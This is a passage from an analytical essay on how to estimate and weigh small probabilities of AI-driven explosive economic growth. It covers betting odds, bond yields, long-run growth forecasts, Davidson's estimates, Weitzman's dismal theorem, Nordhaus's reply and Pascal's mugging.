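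Bets of this kind become much less useful as the growth rate rises, because the winner gets paid when money is worth least to them. Suppose again that an extra dollar is worth half as much to someone who is twice as rich, and that the bettor's income rises with everyone else's. Someone offered four to one on growth of 15 percent should then take the bet only if they think the chance is at least 22 percent, rather than 20. For growth of 1,000 percent at the same odds, the minimum would be 73 percent. Someone who thought the chance was 1 percent would need odds of nearly 1,100 to one, and would have to trust the loser to pay after an unprecedented upheaval. The MacAskill–Moll bet has no money held in reserve and relies on the bettors' reputations.

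### What bond prices can show

Bond markets involve far more money than any bet, and some economists argue that bond prices would already reflect a growth explosion if one were approaching. Under the Ramsey rule, people who expect to be much richer will lend only at a high real interest rate (the rate after inflation). People who expect AI to kill them would have little reason to save, which would also push rates up. Low real rates therefore seem to be evidence against both outcomes.

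With impatience of 3 percent a year and θ = 1, the rule implies that growth of 15.4 percent requires a return of about 18 percent. In Anthropic's extreme scenario, the return on capital rises only from 6.5 to 8.3 percent, because the model does not yet connect returns to growth in this way. Korinek and colleagues plan to add the connection and expect it could raise the return substantially.

But these calculations assume that people are sure of the growth, and the effect is far smaller if they merely think it possible. Take a bond that pays a fixed amount of purchasing power in 30 years. Suppose that there is a probability *p* that everyone will by then be *X* times richer than they would otherwise have been. With θ = 1, the payment is worth 1/*X* as much to people in that case, so the bond's price today falls to

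1 − *p* + *p*/*X*

of what it would have been, and its yearly yield rises by −ln(1 − *p* + *p*/*X*)/30. The table gives the rise in percentage points:

| Probability | One year of 1,000% growth | Ten years of 30% growth | Five years of 1,000% growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 8 | 8 | 40 |
| 50% | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.3 |
| 10% | 0.32 | 0.32 | 0.35 |
| 1% | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.03 |

If investors were certain of even one year of 1,000 percent growth within 30 years, long-term real yields would be about 8 points higher than otherwise. Yields on American government bonds are nowhere near that high, so investors clearly don't regard such growth as certain. But a 10 percent probability would add only a third of a point, which ordinary news about inflation or government borrowing can easily hide, and the effect of a 1 percent probability would be too small to detect.

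Bond prices are useful evidence against the view that explosive growth is very likely within a few decades, but they provide almost no information about small probabilities or how fast the growth would be. A bond can't lose more than all its value, so a 1 percent chance of explosive growth lowers its price by at most 1 percent, however fast the growth. The price of a 30-year bond also can't be used to distinguish one year of 1,000 percent growth from ten years of 30 percent growth, since both would make people more than ten times as rich before the bond pays out.

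Traders may also be wrong. Few have a reason to study automation in the 2040s, and someone who knows better can't easily profit. Selling borrowed bonds pays off only once other investors change their minds. That could take many years, and losses may force the seller to give up first. Ordinary people who expect to become rich might want to borrow and spend now, but banks lend against present income. These obstacles weaken the argument considerably for a distant explosion, but less for one that many investors could see coming within a year or two.

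Interest rates also depend on who would get richer. In Anthropic's extreme scenario, GDP is 32 percent higher than it would have been without AI, but workers' total income hardly changes, and pay in office and professional jobs is 11.5 percent lower. Workers who feared such a future would save more, which would push interest rates down. So low rates are compatible with some expectation of fast growth, if savers doubt they would share in it.

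### Capability, economics or timing

Karger and colleagues tested Cunningham's conclusion that "the disagreement is about the AI, not about the economics" by breaking down the spread in economists' growth forecasts for 2030. By their measure, economists disagree almost entirely about the economics. Different views about how much growth a given level of AI would bring account for 16 percent of the spread, and different views about how fast AI will improve account for only 0.3 percent. More than four fifths of the spread is each economist's own uncertainty.

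The test probably understates disagreement about AI. Someone who expects machines vastly more intelligent than people by 2030 and someone who expects systems just good enough to count as "rapid" fall under the same scenario, so the test treats any difference between their growth forecasts as disagreement about economics. This matters most for the most extreme forecasts. The sources of disagreement are more mixed between Acemoglu and Aghion and Bunel, who use the same formula but get results that differ tenfold. Nearly half of that gap, measured in logarithms, comes from their estimates of how many tasks AI can affect, and most of the rest comes from how many of those tasks are worth automating and how much that saves.

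Still, several prominent sceptics about growth are not sceptical about AI. Moll and Imas think an explosion in AI's abilities is already happening, but doubt that growth will soon reach double digits. Bryan Caplan, the economist who writes the blog Bet On It, expected to lose an earlier bet about AI to Matthew Barnett but was ready to bet against him again, this time on explosive growth. Better AI alone is unlikely to change these sceptics' minds, though faster growth in the statistics might.

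Others disagree about timing. Hanson sides with those who expect no year of 15 percent growth by 2033, although his work on growth modes points to annual growth of far more than 1,000 percent eventually. These views are consistent because most of his dates for the next transition fall in the second half of this century or later.

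## How to assign a probability to growth without precedent

Forecasters usually start from how often something has happened before, but growth of 1,000 percent a year has no precedent. They can instead fit a curve to ordinary growth rates and extend it to extreme ones, count the times growth could have jumped but didn't, or estimate the probability of each step that would have to come first and multiply the estimates. The resulting probabilities range from practically zero to more than 10 percent, and much of the difference comes from the method.

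### Why a fitted curve cannot settle the matter

Suppose that world growth averages 3 percent a year with a standard deviation of 2 percentage points, and that yearly growth follows a normal curve. Growth of 30 percent is then 13.5 standard deviations above the average, and its probability in any one year is about 8 × 10⁻⁴². Growth of 1,000 percent is nearly 500 standard deviations above the average, and its probability has about 54,000 zeros after the decimal point. If one applies the same average and spread to continuously compounded growth rates, 1,000 percent is only 118 standard deviations above the average, and the number of zeros falls to about 3,000. These estimates depend so heavily on the choice of scale that they contain almost no information about the economy.

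The shape of the curve matters just as much. Statisticians use Student's *t* curve for data with frequent extremes. With the same average and standard deviation as the normal curve, and three degrees of freedom (a setting that makes extremes fairly common), it gives growth of 30 percent a yearly chance of about 1 in 12,000 and growth of 1,000 percent a chance of about 2 in a billion. A century of yearly figures can show how growth varies within a few points of its average, but not which curve is right for rates as high as 30 or 1,000 percent.

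Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, explain why nobody should take such tiny probabilities at face value. A calculation gives the probability of an event only on the condition that the argument behind it is sound. If *X* is the event and *A* means that the argument is sound, then

P(*X*) = P(*X* given *A*) × P(*A*) + P(*X* given not *A*) × P(not *A*)

Suppose a report puts the risk of a catastrophe at one in a billion. If there is one chance in 1,000 that its argument is flawed, and one chance in 1,000 of the catastrophe if the argument is flawed, the overall probability is just over one in a million, about a thousand times the report's figure.

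A 1 percent chance that the normal curve is the wrong model for growth matters more than the probability the curve gives. If 30 percent growth has even a 1 in 1,000 chance each year when the curve is wrong, its overall chance is 1 in 100,000 a year, and the 8 × 10⁻⁴² calculated from the curve makes no difference.

One percent is also a modest allowance for error. Ord and colleagues estimate from retraction rates that more than one scientific paper in 1,000 has a serious flaw, and they regard this as a lower bound. Hospital staff get about 1 to 2 percent of drug doses wrong, even though lives depend on calculating them correctly. About 11 percent of the statistical results in a sample of papers from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal* contained errors. The arithmetic for the normal curve is easy, and the doubt is whether future growth will vary around the same average as past growth.

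*Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) describes a real case of this kind. Critics feared that the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator near Geneva, might create a black hole that would destroy the earth, and the physicist Michelangelo Mangano spoke of probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰. The chance that such an estimate is wrong is far greater than the chance it describes. The collider has since run for years without harm, but we would expect that even if the true probability were much higher than the estimate but still small.

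According to Ord and colleagues, doubt about an argument should raise a calculated probability this close to zero, because almost any alternative is higher. But their formula doesn't determine how much higher. That depends on P(*X* given not *A*), and the normal curve can be wrong in many ways that have nothing to do with explosive growth. Growth might average 1 percent instead of 3, or vary twice as much, without ever approaching 30 percent, let alone 1,000. Model uncertainty is therefore a very good reason to reject a probability of 10⁻⁴², but it gives little support for choosing 1 percent instead.

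### How economists forecast a century ahead

Economists who forecast growth over a century mostly do so to estimate the cost of climate change. In *An Econometric Model of International Long-run Growth Dynamics* (2019), Müller, Stock and Watson used output per person in 113 countries from 1900 to 2017. They first smoothed out every movement shorter than about 15 years, because booms and recessions reveal little about long-run growth. They then split each country's output per person into a worldwide trend and the country's own distance from it. In their model, the trend can grow unusually fast or slowly for decades, but its growth rate always drifts back to a fixed average.

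In an earlier version of their paper, Müller, Stock and Watson expect world output per person to grow by 2.0 percent a year over the next 100 years, with a two-in-three chance that the figure falls between 1.1 and 3.0 percent. People would be three times as rich after a century at the lower rate and 19 times as rich at the higher one. In the published version, *An Econometric Model of International Growth Dynamics for Long-Horizon Forecasting* (2022), they still describe the uncertainty as very wide.

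The width of the range depends on how far the modeller assumes trend growth can depart from its average, because 118 years of data contain too few such departures to measure this. Müller and colleagues assumed a standard deviation of about 1 percentage point, and their estimate hardly changed when they added the data. When they assumed 50 percent more variation, the range for the worldwide trend widened from 0.9–2.7 percent to 0.5–2.9 percent. Even at a standard deviation of 2 points, the most their main version allows, trend growth of 30 percent would lie 14 standard deviations from the average. The negligible probability of explosive growth therefore comes from their assumptions about this variation rather than from the data.

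They had good reasons for assuming a stable process. *Measuring Uncertainty about Long-Run Prediction* (Müller and Watson, 2016) likewise assumes that growth is stationary, which roughly means that its average and variability stay the same over time. Without some such assumption, past growth would be no guide to future growth. Growth in the leading economies has also been steady since 1900. And forecasts that let each country follow its own past can be absurd. When Müller and colleagues tried this, the typical forecast made South Korea more than six times as rich as the United States in 100 years.

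But Davidson points out that a model of this type would find a constant long-run average even in data that showed clear acceleration, because it cannot represent anything else. *Stochastic Forecasting of Labor Supply and Population*, whose forecasts run to 2060, notes that its confidence bands cannot allow for major structural breaks. Bands can be too narrow even without a break as large as full automation. *Modeling and forecasting the COVID‐19 pandemic time‐series data* finds that some long-range forecasts of deaths missed by far more than their stated ranges allowed.

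Ord and colleagues call a model adequate if it predicts the relevant features with the necessary precision. Newton's mechanics is adequate for many purposes, but not for describing electrons in an atom. Similarly, a model with stable growth may be adequate for comparing climate policies but inadequate for estimating the probability that growth stops being stable.

Experts can at least take such a break into account. Christensen, Gillingham and Nordhaus (2018), in *Uncertainty in Forecasts of Long-Run Economic Growth*, surveyed economists and found a median forecast of 2.1 percent annual growth per person from 2010 to 2100, with a standard deviation of 1.1 points, which is wide by the standards of the field. According to *Uncertainty in long-run economic growth likely points toward greater emissions* (2018), a university release about the study, this uncertainty implies a probability of more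 than 35 percent that emissions will exceed the most severe climate scenario then in use.

Davidson reads the results as showing that none of the economists gave more than a 10 percent chance to average growth above 6 percent. He considers this the best evidence from mainstream forecasting against explosive growth. But participants saw growth data only for 1900 to 2000, and the survey had no question about explosive growth. The economists rated their own expertise at about 6 out of 10, and people's ranges for uncertain quantities are usually too narrow.

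A forecast of average growth is much weaker evidence against one year of extraordinary growth than against a century of it. Average growth of 30 percent would lie more than 25 standard deviations above the survey's central forecast. But one year of 1,000 percent growth and 89 years at 2.1 percent give an average of 4.8 percent, which is 2.5 standard deviations above it. On the normal curve that Christensen and his co-authors fitted, averages at least that high have a probability of about 0.6 percent, though most of that probability surely belongs to decades of growth at around 5 percent.

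### What the absence of a precedent shows

If every year since 1900 had the same independent chance of a jump to 1,000 percent growth, that chance was probably no higher than about 2.5 percent. At 2.5 percent a year, 120 years without a jump would have a probability of only 5 percent, which is the usual cut-off in statistics. In general, *n* trials without a success cap the chance per trial at

1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

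or roughly 3/*n* when *n* is large. The cap depends on what one counts as a trial:

| One trial is | Trials so far | Cap per trial | Trials left before 2100 | Cap by 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A year since 1900 | 120 | 2.5% | 74 | 84% |
| A year since 10,000 BCE | 12,000 | 0.025% | 74 | 1.8% |
| A doubling of output since 1900 | 5 | 45% | 3 | 83% |
| A doubling of output since 10,000 BCE | 16 | 17% | 3 | 43% |
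| A growth mode | 3 | 63% | 1, if it comes | 63% |

The number of doublings left is based on growth staying at about 3 percent until the jump. Counting in years or in doublings makes almost no difference for the modern period, because growth has been steady since 1900. The choice matters enormously over the whole of history, because output took thousands of years to double in ancient times and takes 23 years now.

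These figures are upper limits, not estimates, and the same limits apply to growth of a million percent or anything else that has never happened. Laplace's rule of succession gives an estimate. After *n* trials without a success, it puts the chance of success on the next trial at 1/(*n* + 2). After 120 years without growth of 1,000 percent, that is 0.8 percent for the next year, and the chance of at least one such year by 2100 is 38 percent. But the rule initially treats every yearly chance as equally likely, so it starts from a 50 percent chance in the first year, which nobody would accept for 1900.

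Past and future years may not be comparable either. In 1950 no machine could replace most workers, so there was practically no chance of output rising elevenfold in a year. That chance may be different once machines can replace them. The relevant reference class (the set of past cases from which a forecaster takes a starting probability) might be years in which machines could do all the work, and so far there have been none. A century without such growth is strong evidence that ordinary economies don't grow this fast, but it provides almost no evidence about fully automated ones.

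The Foundation for American Innovation groups AI with general-purpose technologies such as electricity. It cites the economist Thomas Philippon, who found two breaks in British growth between 1600 and 1914 and one in American productivity around 1930. None brought growth near 30 percent a year. The Foundation therefore expects AI to speed up growth, possibly dramatically but only temporarily. The comparison is a reasonable starting point for AI that helps people work, but none of those earlier technologies could take over the remaining human tasks.

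For a full forecast, Davidson calculated how much the growth rate had changed each time output rose by a given factor in the past, then drew future changes at random from these past changes, giving somewhat more weight to recent ones. On average, the growth rate had risen by about 40 percent with each doubling of output. Unlike Roodman's simulations, his start from the world's actual recent growth. They give even odds of explosive growth by 2093, about half a century later than Roodman's do, and in 15 percent of them explosive growth never occurs.

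If continuous growth rates rose by 40 percent with every doubling of output, growth would go from 30 to 1,000 percent a year in only seven or eight years. But reaching 1,000 percent from today's rate would take between 12 and 13 doublings, making output about 6,000 times its present size. That is twice as much as solar power on earth could support at today's energy use per unit of output. Extrapolating from past growth can therefore produce a forecast of 1,000 percent even where physical limits would probably prevent it.

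### The argument from ignorance

Davidson's own view starts from the conflict between the steady growth of the past century and the apparent acceleration before it. Davidson argues that someone who doesn't know why growth accelerated in the past should be open to it accelerating again. To rule that out, they would have to reject either the possibility that sufficiently capable AI arrives this century or every model in which such AI makes growth explode.

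The argument also applies to people who think growth rose in a single step around the Industrial Revolution. To rule out explosive growth, they would have to believe that no further step will follow. Being unable to imagine another step is weak evidence that none will come.

This is a sound objection to certainty, but it gives no number. It also applies in the other direction, because someone who doesn't understand growth can't rule out stagnation. Davidson in fact considers slow growth the likeliest outcome:

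| Growth in world output per person before 2100 | Davidson's probability |
|---|---|
| Above 30% a year for more than ten years | about 30% |
| Above 5% for more than twenty years, but no explosion | about 8% |
| Between 1.5 and 5% | about 25% |
| Below 1.5% | about 40% |

The figures add up to slightly more than 100 percent because he rounded them. He warns that on a different day he might have put the probability of explosive growth as low as 15 percent or as high as 60, and he is confident only that it is above 10 percent.

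To reach 30 percent, he first estimated the chance that by 2080 AI could do any job a top worker can do remotely. His estimate of 44 percent was a weighted average of 50 percent from a framework based on the cost of computing (weight 0.7), 45 percent from an expert survey (0.15), and 15 percent from his own study of past technologies (0.15). He then put the chance that such AI would tend to cause explosive growth at 80 percent, and the chance that no unforeseen bottleneck would prevent it at 75 percent. Multiplying the three gives about 26 percent, and he added a little for explosive growth without AI.

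Benjamin Jones, in *Comments on "Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?"*, declined to give a number but called growth of 30 percent very unlikely. Doubling productivity every two and a half years would almost certainly require new equipment throughout the economy, and owners of the old equipment and workers trained to use it would try to block the change. Automation may also leave the bottleneck in place. Self-driving cars replace drivers, but adding more of them doesn't get anyone across town faster and may create traffic jams. Research can stall in the same way if testing the next theory requires a bigger particle collider.

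Davidson replied that world output per person would rise a hundredfold if everyone consumed as much as people who now spend $1 million a year, and that this would not need much new infrastructure. At 30 percent growth, that rise would take about 18 years. The reply shows that people could want far more than they have, but Davidson surely underestimates the building work, since the rich spend a lot on large houses and travel. At 1,000 percent a year, builders would have less than two years to do that work, which makes Jones's objection much stronger.

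The Foundation for American Innovation argues that fitting growth models to the past is often little more than curve fitting, and that there is no good reason to think the estimated returns to research would hold far outside present conditions. Davidson allowed for this only by lowering one probability from 90 to 80 percent. That reduction seems small for 30 percent growth and far too small for 1,000 percent.

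### Multiplying the steps

One can extend Davidson's method to 1,000 percent by adding two more steps. Machines and power plants would have to be able to double in 3.5 months, and the whole economy would then have to grow at that pace for a year. Each probability below assumes that the earlier steps have happened:

| Step, before 2100 | Low | High |
|---|---|---|
| AI able to replace human workers arrives in time | 45% | 90% |
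| World growth then passes 30% a year | 10% | 75% |
| New technology lets machines and power plants double in 3.5 months | 5% | 50% |
| The whole economy grows elevenfold within a year | 5% | 50% |
| All four | 0.011% | 17% |

In the first row, 45 percent is roughly the probability Davidson reached in 2021, and 90 percent is the highest estimate he considered. His own figure is the low one here because AI has advanced a long way since then. In the second row, 10 percent is the bottom of Matt Clancy's range in the Asterisk debate, and 75 percent is what Davidson would have said if he had judged the step as a whole. Nobody has published estimates for the last two steps, so those figures only illustrate what a sceptic and an enthusiast might think. The sceptic could point to the long supply chains for chips and precision machinery, and to the permits, buyers and energy that such growth would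 need. The enthusiast could point to designs like Binder's solar film and to how little anyone knows about what vastly more capable engineers could build.

The results differ by a factor of 1,500, from about 1 in 9,000 to 1 in 6, and different ways of averaging them give different answers. Multiplying the geometric means of the rows gives 0.4 percent. If the low and high figures in each row are equally likely, independently of the other rows, the ordinary averages should be multiplied instead, which gives 2.2 percent. If either the sceptic or the enthusiast is right about every row, with even odds, the answer is 8.4 percent. It falls to 1.7 percent if the enthusiast has only a one in ten chance of being right. In all these averages, most of the probability comes from the cases in which the optimistic figures are right, so the result depends mainly on how likely one thinks those cases are.

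### Extending the tail

A shorter route starts from the probability of growth above 30 percent and assumes that the tail beyond it follows a power law. The chance that growth exceeds some higher rate *g*, in percent a year, is then

P(growth above *g*) = P(growth above 30) × (30/*g*)^α

A larger exponent α makes the tail thinner. Since nobody has seen growth in this range, no data can supply the exponent, but one can work it out from a single judgement about how much of the explosive-growth probability lies above 60 percent a year:

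| Share above 60% a year | Exponent | Share above 1,000% a year | Probability of 1,000% if explosive growth has 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| One half | 1 | 3% | 0.9% |
| One quarter | 2 | 0.09% | 0.03% |
| One tenth | 3.3 | 0.0009% | 0.0003% |

The last row is one way to express Clancy's remark that most of his probability lies near the bottom of the explosive range. With a starting probability of 10 percent for explosive growth, the values in the final column would be a third as large.

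The result also depends on the scale used to measure growth. On a scale of continuous growth rates instead of percentages, 1,000 percent is only nine times as high as 30 percent, and the share above it rises to 11 percent for an exponent of 1 and to 1.2 percent for an exponent of 2. Continuous rates are probably the better choice because they correspond to how fast machines have to reproduce, but a power law may not hold on either scale.

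A power law also assumes that probability falls smoothly as the growth rate rises, but an economy might have thresholds. Binder estimates that existing and older production methods could support growth of at most about 640 percent a year, so the probability might drop sharply just beyond that. But if growth feeds on itself as it does in Roodman's model, an economy that passes 30 percent will also pass 1,000 percent a few years later unless something stops it. The share could then be far more than 3 percent. Choosing an exponent therefore means guessing whether growth would level off after the first acceleration or keep speeding up, which engineering hasn't settled.

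### From "cannot be ruled out" to a real probability

Giving 1,000 percent growth a probability of exactly zero would be a mistake, because no evidence could ever raise that probability. Someone who starts at one in a million, and then sees evidence that is 1,000 times more likely if such growth is coming than if it isn't, should move to about one in 1,000. A starting probability of zero would have to stay at zero even if the number of power plants began doubling every few months.

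Rough numbers are also often the only ones available. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) notes that the engineers who warned NASA about the space shuttle Challenger had no large statistical trials to rely on. Risk managers commonly have to work with imprecise and contested expert judgements, and when they can't avoid a choice, doing nothing is one of the options.

Giving an outcome a probability of 1 percent requires a positive reason. For growth of 1,000 percent a year, that could be a mechanism capable of doubling the economy every 3.5 months. It isn't enough that nobody can disprove the outcome, because at most 100 mutually exclusive outcomes can have a probability of 1 percent each. If growth between 1,000 and 1,100 percent got 1 percent on those grounds, so would growth between 1,100 and 1,200 percent and every higher range, and the total would exceed 100 percent.

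History often gives less support to forecasts of much faster growth than it seems to. In replying to Jones, Davidson gives the example of an economist in 1600 who is right not to rule out growth of 3 percent a year. But the world economy took another 300 years to reach that rate, so the economist would have been wrong to expect it within 75 years, about the time now left before 2100.

Estimates made by multiplying the probabilities of many steps tend to be too low. If each step has an 80 percent chance, the overall chance is 11 percent after ten steps and 1.2 percent after twenty, so a sceptic can make almost anything look improbable by splitting it into enough steps. The usual error is to forget that each step's probability should assume that all the earlier steps succeeded. If engineers have already built factories that double every few months, they have presumably also solved most of the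 problems with chips and energy, so later steps should get high probabilities. Multiplying along a single chain also leaves out other ways of reaching the same result. Davidson noticed the effect in his own work. He put the chance of explosive growth from human-level AI at 60 percent by multiplying two steps, but would have put it at about 75 percent had he judged it directly.

Vivid scenarios lead people to overestimate the probability of such growth. A story in which AI designs better robots, the robots build factories, and the factories cover a desert with solar film within a year is easier to imagine than an elevenfold rise in output. Yet each added detail can only make the story less probable. Listing the ways it could fail helps correct the estimate, because people rarely picture a delayed permit or a missing transformer as clearly as they picture the robots.

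How much several arguments against such growth should lower its probability depends on whether their possible flaws are independent. Ord and colleagues note that a second, independent argument reduces the chance that both are flawed. Suppose three good arguments against 1,000 percent growth are based on slow supply chains, people's preference for being served by other people, and governments' reluctance to allow such rapid change. If each has a 20 percent chance of being wrong and they are independent, the chance that all three are wrong is 0.8 percent. But if a single development, such as AI far more capable than any human engineer or politician, would overcome all three obstacles, that chance stays close to 20 percent.

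## How much weight extreme scenarios should carry in decisions

Someone who gives 1,000 percent growth a 1 percent chance still has to decide how much that chance should change their plans. The usual method is to calculate an expected value by multiplying the value of each outcome by its probability and adding up the results. For growth this fast, the answer depends heavily on whether "value" means output or well-being.

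### Expected output and expected utility

Suppose next year has a 1 percent chance of 1,000 percent growth and will otherwise bring the usual 3 percent. The small chance raises expected growth from 3 percent to about 13 percent. A finance ministry that based its budget on 13 percent would be badly wrong in 99 cases out of 100.

Extra income matters less to richer people, so economists use a utility function, which converts income into a measure of well-being. In the simplest version, utility is the logarithm of income, so every doubling of income adds the same amount of utility. An elevenfold rise adds ln 11 = 2.40, and a 1 percent chance of one adds 0.024 on average. This is slightly less than the ln 1.03 = 0.030 added by an ordinary year of 3 percent growth.

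Logarithmic utility corresponds to θ = 1 in the Ramsey rule. American government guidelines for weighing costs and benefits have used 1.4, according to *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, and many economists prefer 2. In every row of this table, a 1 percent rise in today's income is worth about 0.01:

| θ | 1% chance of an elevenfold rise | Ordinary year of 3% growth | 1% chance of infinite wealth |
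|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (output itself) | 0.10 | 0.030 | infinite |
| 1 | 0.024 | 0.030 | infinite |
| 1.4 | 0.015 | 0.029 | 0.025 |
| 2 | 0.009 | 0.029 | 0.010 |

With θ = 2, an elevenfold rise in output provides ten elevenths of all the well-being that money could ever add, so further growth hardly matters. Even with logarithmic utility, a longer boom raises well-being much less than it raises output. A 1 percent chance of five years at 1,000 percent raises expected output to about 1,600 times its present level, but adds only as much expected well-being as four years of ordinary growth.

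The gain also depends on who receives the additional output. If a tenth of the population got all of it and everyone else's income stayed the same, the average gain in logarithmic utility would be 0.46 instead of 2.40.

These figures may still be too low, because they treat every benefit as extra income. A cure for a fatal disease can be worth far more to a patient than it adds to GDP. But most such cures wouldn't require an economy that grows elevenfold in a year, so this is a better reason to value medical research than to value 1,000 percent growth.

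### Losses and the balance of power

With logarithmic utility, a fall in income to one eleventh does exactly as much harm as an elevenfold rise does good. With θ = 2, the fall does eleven times as much harm as the rise does good. Someone with those preferences should give up their present income for a gamble on the two outcomes only if the chance of the fall is below 1 in 12. The dangers that might come with very fast growth can therefore matter much more than the wealth.

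MacAskill and Moorhouse list many such dangers, including AI systems that escape human control, new weapons, and small groups that use AI to seize power. Larger output alone would make some of them worse. For example, a nuclear war would be more destructive if the economy had built a thousand times as many warheads.

Growth of 1,000 percent would also make small differences in timing extremely important. Suppose two countries have equally large economies and one starts growing a year before the other. At 3 percent growth, its economy is 3 percent larger when the other starts. At 30 percent, it is 30 percent larger, and at 1,000 percent, eleven times as large. MacAskill and Moorhouse worry that authoritarian states could get ahead by forcing people to save more or by ignoring environmental rules. Once the larger economy ran short of energy, the other would catch up, unless the leader had already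 disarmed its rival or taken control of the resources both needed.

Wealth can also reduce danger. As people get richer, they tend to spend a larger share of their income on safety, and they have more to lose from a war. Rivals would also have good reason to cooperate, since a tenth of an economy eleven times as large is more than the whole of today's. But they would have to recognise the opportunity and come to trust each other within what might be only months at this rate of growth.

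### Weitzman's dismal theorem

The economist Martin Weitzman developed the best-known argument that improbable disasters can dominate a decision. Weitzman (2009), in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, asks how much people should give up today to have one more unit of consumption, guaranteed, in the distant future. His argument has five steps:

1. Set today's consumption at 1 and call future consumption *C*. Growth between now and then is *Y* = ln *C*. A little extra consumption in the future is worth *C*^(−θ), which rises without limit as *C* approaches zero.
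2. The guaranteed unit is therefore worth the average of *e*^(−θ*Y*) over all possible futures, reduced somewhat for impatience.
3. If *Y* follows a normal curve whose average and spread people know, this average is finite. Worse disasters become improbable faster than the extra unit becomes valuable.
4. But nobody knows the spread. People have to estimate it from a limited number of observations, and averaging over all the spreads it might have turns the normal curve into Student's *t* curve. This has fat tails, so the probability of a disaster falls only as a power of its size.
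5. The value of the extra unit still rises exponentially as *Y* falls. It outruns the falling probability, and the average becomes infinite.

Taken literally, the result means that people should give up almost everything now to protect themselves against ruin later. More data would not change this, because the tails stay fat after any finite number of observations.

Weitzman did not take the infinity literally. He set a minimum level of consumption, below which people die, and derived it from how much consumption people would give up to reduce the risk of catastrophe. His dismal theorem states that the value of the guaranteed unit grows without limit as people become willing to give up more consumption to reduce that risk. In practice, the answer depends on how much civilisation is worth, which nobody knows. If it is worth 1,000 times a year's consumption per person and θ is 2, people should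 give up 83 percent of their consumption to avoid a 0.5 percent chance of its end. With the same θ, the share falls to 33 percent if civilisation is worth 100 times a year's consumption and rises to 98 percent if it is worth 10,000 times.

### Nordhaus's reply

William Nordhaus, who pioneered the economics of climate change, accepted the mathematics of the dismal theorem but doubted that its conditions often hold. *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events* (Nordhaus, 2010) distinguishes problems in which unlikely extremes matter somewhat from those in which they outweigh everything else. A city might plan for the worst earthquake in 100 years, then check whether it would plan differently for the worst in 1,000 or 10,000. Usually its building rules would stop changing much as it considered rarer earthquakes. If the dismal theorem applied, the city would have to keep moving its buildings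 further from the fault.

Fat tails alone aren't enough to produce this result. Suppose that the chance of consumption falling below a fraction *c* of its present level shrinks in proportion to *c*ᵏ. Expected utility is then finite as long as

θ < *k* + 1

Nordhaus estimated *k* from falls in output per person in 188 countries between 1950 and 2007. Output fell by at least 15 percent in 11 percent of the ten-year periods he examined. His estimates of *k* ranged from about 2.3 to 4.5. Even with the lowest estimate, θ would have to be above 3.3, which is more than most economists assume. But a war or a commodity crash in one country is a poor guide to a catastrophe that affects every country at once, because no country would be left to send help.

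Nordhaus also thought the utility function was unrealistic near zero consumption. Under that function, people should spend $10 trillion to deflect an asteroid that would reduce consumption to zero, even if the chance of impact were 1 in 10^1,000,000. Societies accept tiny risks of ruin when removing them costs too much. The theorem also doesn't account for what policy can change. If nothing could stop the worst asteroids, the risk of them shouldn't affect anyone's decisions.

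*Reactions to the Nordhaus Critique* (Weitzman, 2009) answers an earlier version of these objections. Weitzman agrees that nobody would pay an infinite amount, but he argues that removing the infinity does not solve the problem, because the result still depends on exactly where and how the analyst cuts off the tail. This is a convincing warning against precise-looking estimates. It gives little help in choosing a policy, though, and Weitzman admitted that he did not know how much more cautious people should be. One empirical test, *High Impact, Low Probability* (2011), put fat-tailed distributions into a climate-economy model and found that welfare estimates depended strongly on the tails, although how much people discount the future could still matter.

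### Why very high growth is different

The theorem depends on outcomes in which people have almost nothing. At the other end of the distribution, each extra unit of consumption adds less utility than the last, so a fat tail of very high growth adds little to expected utility. With θ = 2, the entire upper tail is worth at most 1 on the scale used above, even if it includes infinite wealth.

If growth follows Student's *t* curve, however, expected output (the average of *e*^*Y*) is infinite, for the same reason that Weitzman's average is. This result mirrors the dismal theorem, except that the best futures determine the average, and its value depends on where physical limits cap output. This is a strong reason not to judge a policy by its effect on expected output.

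Weitzman's argument can still apply to a disaster that comes with fast growth. He included "runaway computer systems" in a list of dangers that might be comparable to climate change, though he thought climate change was more worrying, a judgment he called "little more than raw intuition". But the argument gives weight to the disaster itself, which might happen just as easily in an economy growing by 5 percent a year. Growth of 1,000 percent matters only to the extent that it makes the disaster more likely or harder to stop.

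### Tiny chances of vast rewards

Blaise Pascal argued in the seventeenth century that even a small chance of infinite happiness in heaven outweighs anything a believer gives up on earth. In a modern variant, Pascal's mugging, an unarmed stranger asks for your wallet and promises an enormous reward in return. You think he is almost certainly lying, but he can always promise enough to make the expected value of giving it to him positive.

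Suppose a stranger asks you for $100 and promises to make the world economy grow by 1,000 percent a year for 20 years. You give this one chance in a quadrillion. Output would rise by a factor of 7 × 10²⁰, so paying would make expected output hundreds of thousands of times larger. But if everyone earns $50,000 and utility is logarithmic, the promise is worth only 0.0004 units of utility, added up over 8 billion people, while $100 is worth 0.002 to you. Keeping the money is better, though a promise of 105 years of growth at the same odds would reverse that. With a relative risk aversion (θ) of 2, no promise of wealth would be enough, because even infinite riches for everybody would be worth only 0.000008 at those odds.

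A stranger's promise of economic growth should also be less credible the longer the growth is supposed to last. Growth at this rate would hit the limit set by the speed of light long before 105 years had passed, so the chance that he is telling the truth falls far below one in a quadrillion. This is a good answer to a promise of growth, but it doesn't work for every reward he might offer.

In philosophy, "fanaticism" is the view that a small enough chance of a large enough reward can outweigh any certain good. It is harder to avoid than it seems. *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values* (Beckstead and Thomas, 2023) describes a dying person who has a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to trade it for ten years with a probability of 99.9 percent, then a hundred years with a probability 0.1 percent lower, and so on. Each trade looks excellent, but after 50,000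 of them the person has less than one chance in 10²¹ of living for 10^50,000 years and will almost certainly die that night.

Beckstead and Thomas prove that any theory of such choices must either accept trades of this kind to the end, refuse one of them however large the reward, or deny that if *A* is better than *B* and *B* better than *C*, then *A* is better than *C*. The main positions all have a cost:

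| Position | Cost |
|---|---|
| Value has an upper limit | Near the limit, no gain justifies even a slight increase in risk |
| Probabilities below some threshold count as zero | Near the threshold, a minute fall in probability outweighs any gain |
| Vast rewards can outweigh tiny probabilities | One should give up any certain good for an almost certain nothing |
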